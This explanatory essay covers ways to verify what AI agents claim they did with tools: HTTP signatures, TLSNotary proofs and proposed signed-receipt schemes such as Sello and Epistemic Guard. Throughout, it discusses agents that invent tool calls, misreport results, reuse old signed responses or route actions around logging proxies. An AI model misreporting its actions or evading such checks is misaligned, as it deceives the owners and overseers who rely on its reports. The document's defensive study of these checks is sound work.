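*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) defines a standard way to sign individual requests and responses. Software between the two sides often changes harmless details of a message, such as the order of its headers, which would break a signature on the exact bytes. The server therefore chooses which components to cover and signs a text that lists them one per line. The checker builds the same text from her copy of the message and verifies the signature against it.

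Suppose the agent sends `{"refund":"R-17","amount":68600}` and gets back `{"status":"accepted"}`. The processor could sign the components below. The `req` flag marks the components that come from the request.

| Signed component | Value | What an agent could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|---|
| `"@status"` | 200 | Turn an error code into a success code |
| `"content-digest"` | Hash of the response body | Change "declined" to "accepted" |
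| `"@method";req` | POST | Present a lookup as a request for a refund |
| `"@authority";req` | api.processor.example | Present a test server's response as one from the live service |
| `"@path";req` | /refunds | Present the answer to another kind of request |
| `"content-digest";req` | Hash of the request body | Change the amount it claims to have requested |

The signed text always ends with a line that lists the components, usually with the time of signing and the name of the key. An agent therefore can't shorten the list without invalidating the signature.

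The standard has no direct way to sign a message body, so the processor puts a hash of the body in a header called Content-Digest and signs that header. The checker has to verify the signature, then hash the body and compare the result with the header. If she checked only the signature, an agent could replace the body and leave the old header in place without being detected.

The response doesn't repeat the request, so she also needs a copy of what the agent sent. She can safely take it from the agent, because an altered copy would have a different hash. But if the agent has deleted the request, she can't verify even a genuine response. The processor's signature can cover the request's body only if the agent's software put a Content-Digest header in the request. A processor that wants its responses to serve as evidence should reject requests without this header.

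Backman and colleagues use "signature" for both MACs and digital signatures, and the standard allows either, so a checker should find out which one the service uses. She should also accept only signatures made with the processor's key, because an agent can add a valid signature with its own key.

### A genuine response to a different request

Suppose the processor signs the status code and body of its response but nothing from the request. On Monday, the agent refunds $6.86 for a sandwich and receives a signed "accepted". It then writes a request for $686, which it never sends, and shows it to the passenger together with Monday's response. The signature is valid and the processor did send that response, so she concludes that $686 is on its way. Checking the time of signing wouldn't help her, because the agent can claim that it requested the $686 on Monday.

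If the processor also signs the hash of the request body, the check fails, because the two requests have different hashes. A response that repeated the refund number and the amount would also expose the trick. But a signature on the request can't distinguish two identical requests, so each should contain something unique, such as the number R-17. A checker with her own access to the processor can look up the refund and ask for a signature that includes a nonce she chose, which no old response contains.

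*Request-Response Binding Issues in httpbis-message-signatures-15* (Jackson, 2023) describes a flaw in how a draft of the standard linked responses to requests. In the draft's example, the client signed its request, and the server then signed the client's signature instead of the contents of the request. With several common algorithms, a dishonest client can choose an unusual public key that makes one signature valid for many messages. An agent with such a key could request $6.86, receive the signed response, and later swap in a request for $686, and both signatures would still verify.

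Jackson worked from the text of the draft and had not tried the attack on real software. The final standard says that servers should sign all the components the client signed, and recommends against signing the client's signature. The flaw matters particularly here because the client is the agent, whose account the checker wants to test.

### What open banking signs

Open banking, which lets customers give apps access to their bank accounts through APIs, is a natural place to look for signed responses. Many schemes use FAPI, a set of security rules from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. According to youngju.dev (2026), a technical blog, the national schemes in Brazil, the United Kingdom, Australia and Saudi Arabia use it. But a scheme can use FAPI without adopting its separate rules for signing messages.

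The OpenID Foundation's members approved those rules as final in September 2025, with 87 votes in favour, none against and 20 abstentions (Jordan, 2025, *FAPI 2.0 Message Signing Final Specification Approved*). Software makers had been able to test their products against them since July (OpenID Foundation, 2025, *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile and FAPI 2.0 Message Signing*).

However, the final rules mostly cover how an app gets permission, not what it does afterwards. Tonge, Fett and Heenan (2025), in *FAPI 2.0 Message Signing*, list the messages:

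| Message | Who signs it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation request | The app | Asks for access to the customer's account |
| Authorisation response | The bank's authorisation server | Returns a temporary code if the customer agrees |
| Introspection response | The bank's authorisation server | Tells another server whether an access token is valid |
| ID token | The bank's authorisation server | Identifies the customer who logged in |

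Suppose an agent reports that it paid a $90 electricity bill through open banking. None of the signed messages is the bank's answer to the payment instruction. The signed request comes from the app, so it helps the bank if the app later denies making it. The bank's signed response contains a temporary code rather than an account number and an amount, and Tonge and colleagues concede that this may limit its value for non-repudiation. They also warn that the signatures cover individual messages, not sequences of them, and do not prove that a particular person started a request.

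Earlier drafts did cover API responses. According to OpenID Foundation's *Separate out HTTP signatures from the message signing spec*, the working group moved that part into a separate specification because it was delaying the rest and no scheme considering FAPI 2.0 was known to need it immediately. That part had also contained the flaw Jackson described, according to OpenID Foundation's *Issue with http sig request/response binding*. In OpenID Foundation's *Implementations of FAPI2 Message Signing*, the group wanted to find software that used HTTP signatures before developing tests for them, and was still looking.

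Authlete's *Class FapiResourceResponseSigner* documents a software library for signing API responses under the separate specification. Its sample signature covers the request's method and address and the response's status and digest. National schemes can also set their own signing rules. But a checker can't assume that an open-banking payment produces a signed response from the bank, so for the electricity bill she should probably start with the bank statement.

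### Proving what a server sent without its signature

TLSNotary's *Introduction* describes a way to prove what a website sent without any help from the website. A research lab of the Ethereum Foundation develops the software. It could help the passenger, who can't log in to the airline's account at the processor. The airline's software would log in and prove to hers what the refund record contains:

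1. The airline's software connects to the processor. It carries out the TLS handshake jointly with the passenger's software through multi-party computation (MPC), a technique that lets two computers calculate a result without showing each other their secret inputs. Each ends up with a share of the session keys, and neither has a whole key.
2. The two programs jointly encrypt the airline's request for the refund record, including its login details. The airline's software sends it.
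3. The processor returns the record, encrypted as usual. The passenger's software sees only the encrypted data.
4. The airline's software reveals the parts of the record she needs, such as the refund number, amount and status. It hides the rest, including the login details.
5. The passenger's software checks that these parts match the encrypted data and that the server's certificate belongs to the processor's domain.

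In a simplified picture, the session key is K = K₁ ⊕ K₂, where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The airline's software holds K₁ and the passenger's holds K₂. Every possible K is equally likely to someone who knows only K₁. The airline therefore can't compute a valid MAC for a false record, though it could with an ordinary TLS connection.

TLSNotary can't authenticate a response that the agent saved last week, because the passenger's software has to take part while the connection is open. The airline can instead open a new connection and prove what the record contains now. This is often better evidence, because the current record should also show whether the refund failed after the processor accepted it.

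TLSNotary is more than a decade old, but its developers rebuilt it in 2022. By then, academic researchers had published two other designs, DECO and TLS-N. DECO also splits the session keys. The client has to commit to the encrypted response before it receives the other share of the keys, so it can't change the response afterward. *TLS Notary*, a set of notes from the blockchain software company Nethermind, describes DECO and TLSNotary as having the same functions.

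TLS-N extends TLS so that the server signs a record of the session, including the client's requests. The client can hide private parts of the record and show the rest to anyone, and no third party has to take part. But TLS-N works only with servers that support the extension, and a processor willing to install it could instead sign its responses with HTTP signatures.

### The cost of splitting the keys

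MPC requires a lot of communication. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports that the client has to upload about 30 MB before the handshake begins. The tests used a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response, so the upload was about 10,000 times their combined size. The upload takes about 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second. The two sides also exchange messages about 40 times during the handshake, which adds further delay if they are far apart.

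TLSNotary therefore added a faster method in 2026, which it describes in *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026). The passenger's software relays the encrypted traffic between the airline and the processor and keeps a copy. The airline's software does the handshake alone and knows the whole session key, but it can't change the passenger's copy.

Afterwards, the airline's software has to show that its keys belong to that traffic. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a statement without revealing the secret behind it. Each side ends a TLS handshake with a Finished message, which contains a value that depends on the connection's master secret and the earlier handshake messages. The airline's software proves that its master secret produces the values in the recorded Finished messages. The passenger's software then checks the MAC on each part of the processor's response to link the response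 to the same handshake.

| Simulated connection | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

In TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026), a typical API response of about 10 KB took about 5 seconds in MPC mode on a fast connection, or 10 seconds in a browser. The non-browser figure is an average of ten runs by the developers. Larger responses take longer, but not dramatically so.

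A passenger can easily wait 15 seconds for proof of one refund. Proving every tool call would be harder for an operator, since 1,000 calls in MPC mode would require about 30 GB of uploads. It would make more sense to prove only disputed or expensive actions, by looking up the records afterwards.

Proxy mode is weaker because it also relies on the network connection between the passenger's software and the processor. Someone working with the airline who controlled that connection could replace the processor's response. The processor's certificate wouldn't prevent this, because the airline's software knows the session key and could share it. The processor also receives the connection from the passenger's software instead of the airline's, and may block it if that software runs in a data centre, as many services do. TLSNotary recommends MPC mode when the stakes are high.

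In both modes, TLSNotary works only with TLS 1.2, so it cannot be used with a server that accepts only the newer TLS 1.3. PSE's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, lists the work on TLS 1.3 as paused. The software has not reached version 1.0, and the developers withdrew older versions because of a security vulnerability.

### Collusion with the notary

TLSNotary lets a third party, called a notary, take part in the session in the passenger's place, since few passengers would run special software while an airline looks up a refund. The notary holds the other share of the keys and signs a record of the session, which the airline can keep and show to anyone later. The notary sees only encrypted data. In MPC mode it doesn't learn which server the airline contacted, though it does learn the time and the length of the messages.

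The passenger now has to trust the notary. If the notary colludes with the airline, they have both K₁ and K₂, so they can compute K and fabricate a response as easily as the airline could with an ordinary TLS connection. A dishonest notary could also sign the record of a session that never took place. The passenger can't detect either forgery from the record, because the notary's signature is valid.

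TLSNotary's documentation says that the protocol "does not have trust assumptions". If the checker's own software takes part in MPC mode, that claim is reasonable, apart from the usual need to trust the cryptography, the software and the web's certificates. It isn't true of a notary's record, because the checker must then trust the notary to be neutral, as the *FAQ* acknowledges.

The airline therefore shouldn't run or control the notary, just as auditors must not use an intermediary whose controls the company could override. The passenger could also ask for records from several notaries, all of which would have to collude to deceive her. If each notary takes part in a separate session, she can use several to look up a refund but not to request one, because the second request might produce a second refund.

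### Authentic responses that are false

HTTP signatures and TLSNotary can both prove that a server sent certain data, but the data may be false. In the flight-booking test, the agent typed entries into Google Calendar. A TLSNotary proof of those entries would be valid, but it wouldn't show that a reservation existed.

As with DKIM, the checker also has to know the counterparty's real domain, because an agent could register hotel-payments.example, get a certificate for it and publish a page that lists the bill as paid.

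Another problem with TLSNotary is that the client chooses which parts of the session to reveal. An airline could show the passenger "refund R-17, $686" and hide "status: failed" on the next line. She should decide in advance which fields she needs, and treat a hidden status as if the airline had given her no proof.

A proof that the processor accepted a refund, like a Stripe event, does not change if the refund later fails, so the passenger may need a newer proof.

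## Signed receipts for AI tool calls

HTTP signatures and TLSNotary are general tools for proving what a server sent. In 2026, several developers proposed receipts specifically for agents' tool calls, but in many of these designs the agent's own side signs the receipt. If an airline's software signs a receipt for a $686 refund, the receipt shows only that the software recorded a refund, and the payment processor may have no record of it.

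### Who holds the key

Several of the proposals build on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's software sends each tool call to a program called an MCP server, which carries it out or passes it to another service. The payment processor may run that server, or the server may run on the operator's own computer.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) gives the signing key to the agent's runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) gives it to a proxy, a separate local program that all tool calls pass through. Both designs keep the key away from the model but not from the operator.

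*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes Acta receipts, which record whether a policy allowed or denied a tool call. The signer is usually a proxy here, too. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt "records permission, not performance", so it doesn't show that the tool ran.

*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes XAIP, in which the agent signs the receipt and the party that delegated the task can sign it too. For the refund, that party might be the airline's booking software, which gave the agent its instructions but may not have observed what the processor did. If the airline controls both keys, the second signature adds almost nothing. xkumakichi also points out that two independent signers can collude.

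*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that the agent's software and the MCP server each sign every message they send. A signed response from a server run by the payment processor would be evidence from the counterparty. But software without MCPS would keep working, so the agent could still receive unsigned responses.

Figuera writes that in Signet, another project for MCP, the server has had its own key and signed its responses since version 0.4, but in a comparison table marks Signet as lacking service-side signing. The written description is probably right, because it gives the version and the type of key, while the notes to the table cover only Signet's encryption. Signet's list of trusted keys is a file that somebody edits by hand, so a checker would need to find out who added the server's key.

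In Figuera's own protocol, Sello, the service that receives the call signs the receipt.

| Proposal | Who signs | Could a dishonest operator forge the receipt alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Basu's runtime receipts | The agent's runtime, with a MAC | Yes |
| Maxwell's Epistemic Guard | A local proxy | Yes |
| Farley's Acta | Usually a proxy | Yes, if it runs the proxy |
| xkumakichi's XAIP | The agent, sometimes with the party that delegated the task | Yes, unless the checker requires an independent second signature |
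| Signet | The MCP server can sign its response | Yes, if it runs the server |
| Sharif's MCPS | Each side signs its own messages | Yes, if it runs the server |
| Figuera's Sello | The service called | No, unless it gets the service's key |

Acta, XAIP and MCPS are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that individuals have submitted to the IETF. None of them is a standard, and each version expires after six months. The March version of MCPS expired on 14 September 2026. MCP messages were unsigned when Sharif wrote that version, and in August Farley still described MCP as having no built-in auditing or accountability mechanism.

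Designs that sign on the agent's side are easier to deploy because an operator can install them without asking any outside service to change its software. The operator can also use them to check the narrower question of whether the model made the calls described in its output.

### Catching an invented tool call

An honest operator can use its own receipts to catch a model that invents tool calls. In Basu's design, the runtime carries out each call and writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and some facts from the output. The model then writes its answer and cites a receipt for each claim. A checking program detects a mismatch if the answer reports five emails from Alice but the receipt lists three, and it detects an invented call if the cited receipt doesn't exist.

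Basu tested this on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The program caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. Basu reports that it caught 91% of errors overall and raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers. However, the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average only 87%, so the overall rate doesn't match the breakdown. The program also missed almost 6% of invented calls, which is odd because Basu describes looking up a receipt as a deterministic check.

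The receipt's MAC has a gap as well. With K as the runtime's secret key, the published formula is

t = HMAC(K, receipt number | tool | H(input) | H(output) | time).

Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the MAC, but the MAC's formula doesn't include that number. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change the count from three emails to five, and the MAC would still verify. The hash of the output would expose the change only if somebody had kept the output.

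Maxwell's proxy distinguishes four outcomes of a tool call: it finished normally, the tool reported a failure, the server rejected the request before running it, or the server crashed partway through. After the agent writes its reply, a small language model picks out claims of completed actions, and the software flags any claim without a matching receipt of a successful call.

In 60 live test runs, 26 replies contained a false claim of this kind and 34 did not. Maxwell's percentages correspond to these counts:

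| Method | False claims caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Guard | 25 | 13 |
| Epistemic Guard without receipts | 25 | 24 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B as judge | 26 | 12 |
| Phi-4-14B as judge | 26 | 21 |

The receipts prevented 11 false alarms but didn't help the software catch more false claims. Seven of the remaining 13 false alarms were honest reports that the agent had attempted something and failed. The other six involved tool names that the software didn't recognise.

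The Mistral judge did about as well as the specialised software. Advani's judges read whole transcripts and did poorly, but Maxwell's judges also received a list of the tool calls that had run. The list may matter more than the choice of judge, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

Maxwell also reports 93.2% accuracy on 250 older test cases. In 100 of these cases, the agent had no tools, so they didn't test whether receipts help. The software scored 91% on those 100 with or without the step that compares claims with receipts.

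The proxy can record only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can also run commands on the computer could send an email that way and leave no receipt.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

An agent can also cite a genuine receipt for the wrong claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by linking each claim in an agent's answer to an exact passage in a source, the version of that source and the sequence of tool calls that led to the answer. A recorder on the agent's side hashes all of these together, and no counterparty signs anything.

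In a test of 1,280 substitutions, such as attaching evidence from one run to a claim from another, the software detected 1,275. It detected 99% of the substitutions that moved claims between answers. Ordinary citations with a separate log detected only 18%, because the citation and the log were each still valid.

The hashes don't test whether the source supports the claim. Hu and colleagues took 16 valid receipts and damaged each in nine ways, for example by reordering events or changing a quotation. The software rejected all 144 damaged receipts. But it accepted all 16 receipts with unsupported claims written to share words with the source. Its simple word test passes a claim if at least half of the claim's words appear in the source, so "Refund of $68 accepted" would pass against a source that says "refund of $68 declined". A stricter test that looks for conflicts wrongly accepted about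 7% of the unsupported claims in a separate set of 384 claim-source pairs.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) applies similar checks when an agent tries to report that it has finished. The agent must cite evidence for each required part of its answer, and a program checks the evidence and recomputes the values. In 288 test cases with a planted fault, the program never let the agent finish, while an existing stopping rule let it finish in 252. A language model that read the full record let it finish in 56, but also held back 18 of 36 correct answers. The program's result of zero probably overstates its reliability, because Liu designed the faults to test obligations that the program was built to enforce.

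In a second experiment, the agents could continue working after the program refused to let them finish. They stopped too early in none of the 66 runs that began with incomplete work, compared with 40 of 66 under the existing rule with its recovery step. This took an average of 0.9 extra turns per run.

All four experiments rely on an honest recorder, and none tests whether an action had an effect in the outside world. Basu simulated the tools' outputs, Hu and colleagues mainly used a fixed set of documents, Liu used synthetic tools, and Maxwell ran the tool servers on one workstation. If a payment server returns a false "ok", Maxwell's proxy will sign an accurate record of that response.

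Acta has an optional field in which an operator's receipt can include statements by outside parties, such as a payment processor. Farley tells checkers to count such a statement as independent only if the outside party signed it, the signature verifies, the checker got the key from somewhere other than the receipt, and the signer of the receipt doesn't control that key. Even then, nothing in the statement links it to the particular tool call, so an operator could attach the same statement to many receipts.

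### How Sello works

Suppose an agent pays a supplier $480 for 40 units through a payment service that uses Sello:

1. The owner creates a pair of encryption keys. Whoever issues the agent's authorisation token puts her public key in the token, along with a list of logs, and signs it.
2. The agent sends the payment request with the token. The service verifies the token's signature, which would fail if the agent had swapped in a different encryption key.
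3. The service makes or refuses the payment and writes a receipt.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key and signs the result with its own private key.
5. It sends the signed receipt to a public log, which returns a proof that it has added the entry.

The receipt contains little about the payment itself:

| Field | For the $480 payment | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A value derived from the token's hash | No |
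| Type of action | "tools/call" | No |
| Input hash | Hash of the payment request | No |
| Output hash | Hash of the service's answer | No |
| Result | "success", "error" or "denied" | No |
| Time | The service's own clock | No |
| Label on the outside | Number of the service's key, hash of the token, address of the log | Yes |

The owner finds the receipt by hashing her copy of the token and searching the logs for that hash. She then checks that the receipt names the log that returned it, verifies the log's proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents. She rejects the receipt if any step fails.

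She still can't see the amount, because the receipt contains only a hash of the request. As with signed HTTP responses, she needs a copy of the request, which she can safely take from the agent. If the agent has deleted it and she knows the exact format, she can write out a request for $480 herself and check whether its hash matches the one in the receipt. A service can avoid this by putting the amount in an optional field.

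The receipt identifies a token, not an agent, so anyone who had copied the token could have made the payment. "Success" is the status the service recorded when it wrote the receipt, and the payment could still fail the next day.

Figuera assumes the attacker has neither the service's signing key nor the owner's decryption key. The owner also has to trust the token's issuer and the registry. If the operator issues its own tokens, it could give the agent a second one with a different encryption key, and the owner wouldn't know to search for it. If the operator controls the registry, it could list its own key as the payment service's. The registry is currently a signed file, which Figuera calls a stopgap.

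### What the public log adds

The service could return its signed receipt through the agent, but the agent could discard it. A public log gives the owner another way to get the receipt and makes it hard to alter or remove later.

The log arranges the hashes of its entries in a structure called a Merkle tree. With four receipts, it hashes each one to get L₁, L₂, L₃ and L₄, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root:

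root = H(H(L₁ ‖ L₂) ‖ H(L₃ ‖ L₄)).

To prove that the third receipt is in the log, the log sends the owner L₄ and H(L₁ ‖ L₂). She computes L₃ from her receipt, combines the three values and compares the result with the root, which changes if any receipt is changed. For a million receipts, she would need only about 20 hashes.

A dishonest log operator could still show different roots to different people. Independent witnesses therefore sign each root, and the owner accepts only roots they have signed.

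The log also records when it received each receipt, which limits the damage from a stolen key. Suppose a thief steals the payment service's key on 10 June and the service revokes it, effective 14 June. If the thief signs a false receipt on 20 June and dates it 1 June, the owner rejects it because the log received it after the revocation. The owner would still accept a false receipt that reached the log on 12 June.

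Signed receipts are small and quick to create and verify. Figuera measured one at 467 bytes, compared with about 30 MB of uploads for a TLSNotary proof in MPC mode. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. At a similar speed, an owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These tests used a simulated log in the same program, so they leave out the time needed to reach a real one. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and send the receipt to the log afterwards. With that order, a receipt that is missing from the log a few seconds after a payment is no cause for suspicion.

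### How complete is the set?

The log's proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the owner has received all the matching receipts. If 20 receipts match her token, a log operator could return only 10, and all 10 would pass every check. An honest operator can also miss some if the log's search index is incomplete. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses by default, may not support searching by token hash without extra software.

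A missing receipt is weaker evidence that a call never happened when search results are incomplete, just as a missing webhook record is when the endpoint may have been down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of an agent's claimed calls are real and that the service logs a receipt for every real call. If the owner's search finds only half of the receipts, failing to find one lowers the probability that the agent made the call only from 90% to 82%.

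Figuera suggests three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its results are complete, the owner could download the whole log and search it herself, or the service could send each receipt to several logs. None of these would reveal a call for which the service never issued a receipt.

Acta has a related problem with receipts removed from the end of a chain. Each receipt can contain the hash of the one before it, so removing one from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the last few leaves a shorter chain that looks complete. Farley notes that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. To detect missing receipts at the end, the checker needs a signed statement that gives the number of receipts and identifies the last one, stored where the signer can't change it.

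The same idea could help with Sello, although the protocol doesn't include it. A payment service could sign a monthly statement such as "17 calls with this token in June". An owner who found only 15 receipts would know that two were missing, and would have reason to question an agent that had reported only 15 payments.

A service can sign the same event twice, so under Sello, the owner counts two receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, action, input and output and fall within the same second. If an agent accidentally paid a bill twice within a second and got the same answer both times, the owner would see one payment. A unique number in each request would prevent this. Even then, a dishonest service could make one payment look like two by putting a later time on the second receipt. XAIP has a similar weakness, because two calls with the same details and timing produce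 identical receipts.

Figuera's main defence against a dishonest service is to compare receipts from several services. This could work for the $480 payment if both the payment service and the supplier signed receipts. But many tool calls, such as changing a customer record, involve only one service, so there is no second receipt to compare.

An agent can also avoid Sello by using services that don't take part. Figuera proposes that a few chosen services issue receipts at regular intervals during a session, whether or not the agent calls them, so that a gap would reveal interference. These receipts would help show that the logging system was working, but they couldn't reveal an email the agent sent through a server that issues no receipts.

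### Why would a service sign?

Figuera reports that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and says that none has a reason to. A service would have to protect another key and, as with delivery receipts, the evidence would mainly help the other side. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, at half a millisecond per call. Operators can install the software behind Acta by themselves, and Farley reports more than 10,000 combined monthly downloads for it. Download counts don't measure how many operators use the software, but we would expect this difference if the main obstacle is the need for outside cooperation.

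Figuera considers three possible incentives, starting with regulation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs for six months. These duties apply to the AI system and its users, so they wouldn't by themselves make a payment service sign anything, but they might lead large users to demand receipts from their suppliers, much as Walmart demanded AS2.

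Payment protocols could also withhold payment until the service issues a receipt. x402 already lets sellers sign receipts but doesn't require it. Withholding payment would work as an incentive only for services that charge for each call.

Finally, services that sign receipts might attract more customers or charge higher prices. This requires customers to understand and check the receipts, and so far they have had none to check.

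### Three claims and two receipts

Suppose services do adopt Sello, and an agent tells its owner, "I ordered 40 units from the supplier, paid $480 and booked a courier to collect them on Friday." The owner searches the logs and finds valid receipts from the supplier and the payment service, both with the result "success", but none from the courier.

Figuera writes that if an agent's own record contains a call that no receipt confirms, "either the agent is lying or the service is colluding". There are many other explanations:

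| Why the courier's receipt may be missing | What the owner could check |
|---|---|
| The agent invented the booking | Whether the runtime or proxy recorded a call to the courier |
| The request never reached the courier | Whether that record shows a timeout or an error |
| The courier doesn't issue receipts | Whether the registry lists a key for the courier |
| The courier hasn't sent the receipt to the log yet | The same search a few hours later |
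| The search missed the receipt | Every log named in the token, or a full copy of each log |
| The agent used a different token | The courier's own records for that address and date |
| The agent booked through another company | Receipts from booking websites and brokers |
| The courier withheld the receipt | The courier's booking confirmation or customer portal |

A receipt from the agent's runtime would help test the first two explanations. If the operator is honest and every call passes through the runtime, a missing runtime record means the agent invented the call. If the record shows that the courier answered "booked", the agent probably reported what it saw, and the receipt is more likely missing because of a problem with the courier or the log.

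She should also compare the input hashes on the two receipts she does have with copies of the requests, because the agent might have ordered 14 units and paid $168. If the hashes match, the supplier's system processed an order for 40 units and the payment service processed a $480 payment. The agent may also have placed a second order that it didn't mention, so she should check every receipt for that token.

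To find out about Friday, she can ask the courier directly what collections it has booked from the supplier's address. If the courier has the booking, she doesn't need the receipt, and if it doesn't, she still has time to book a collection.
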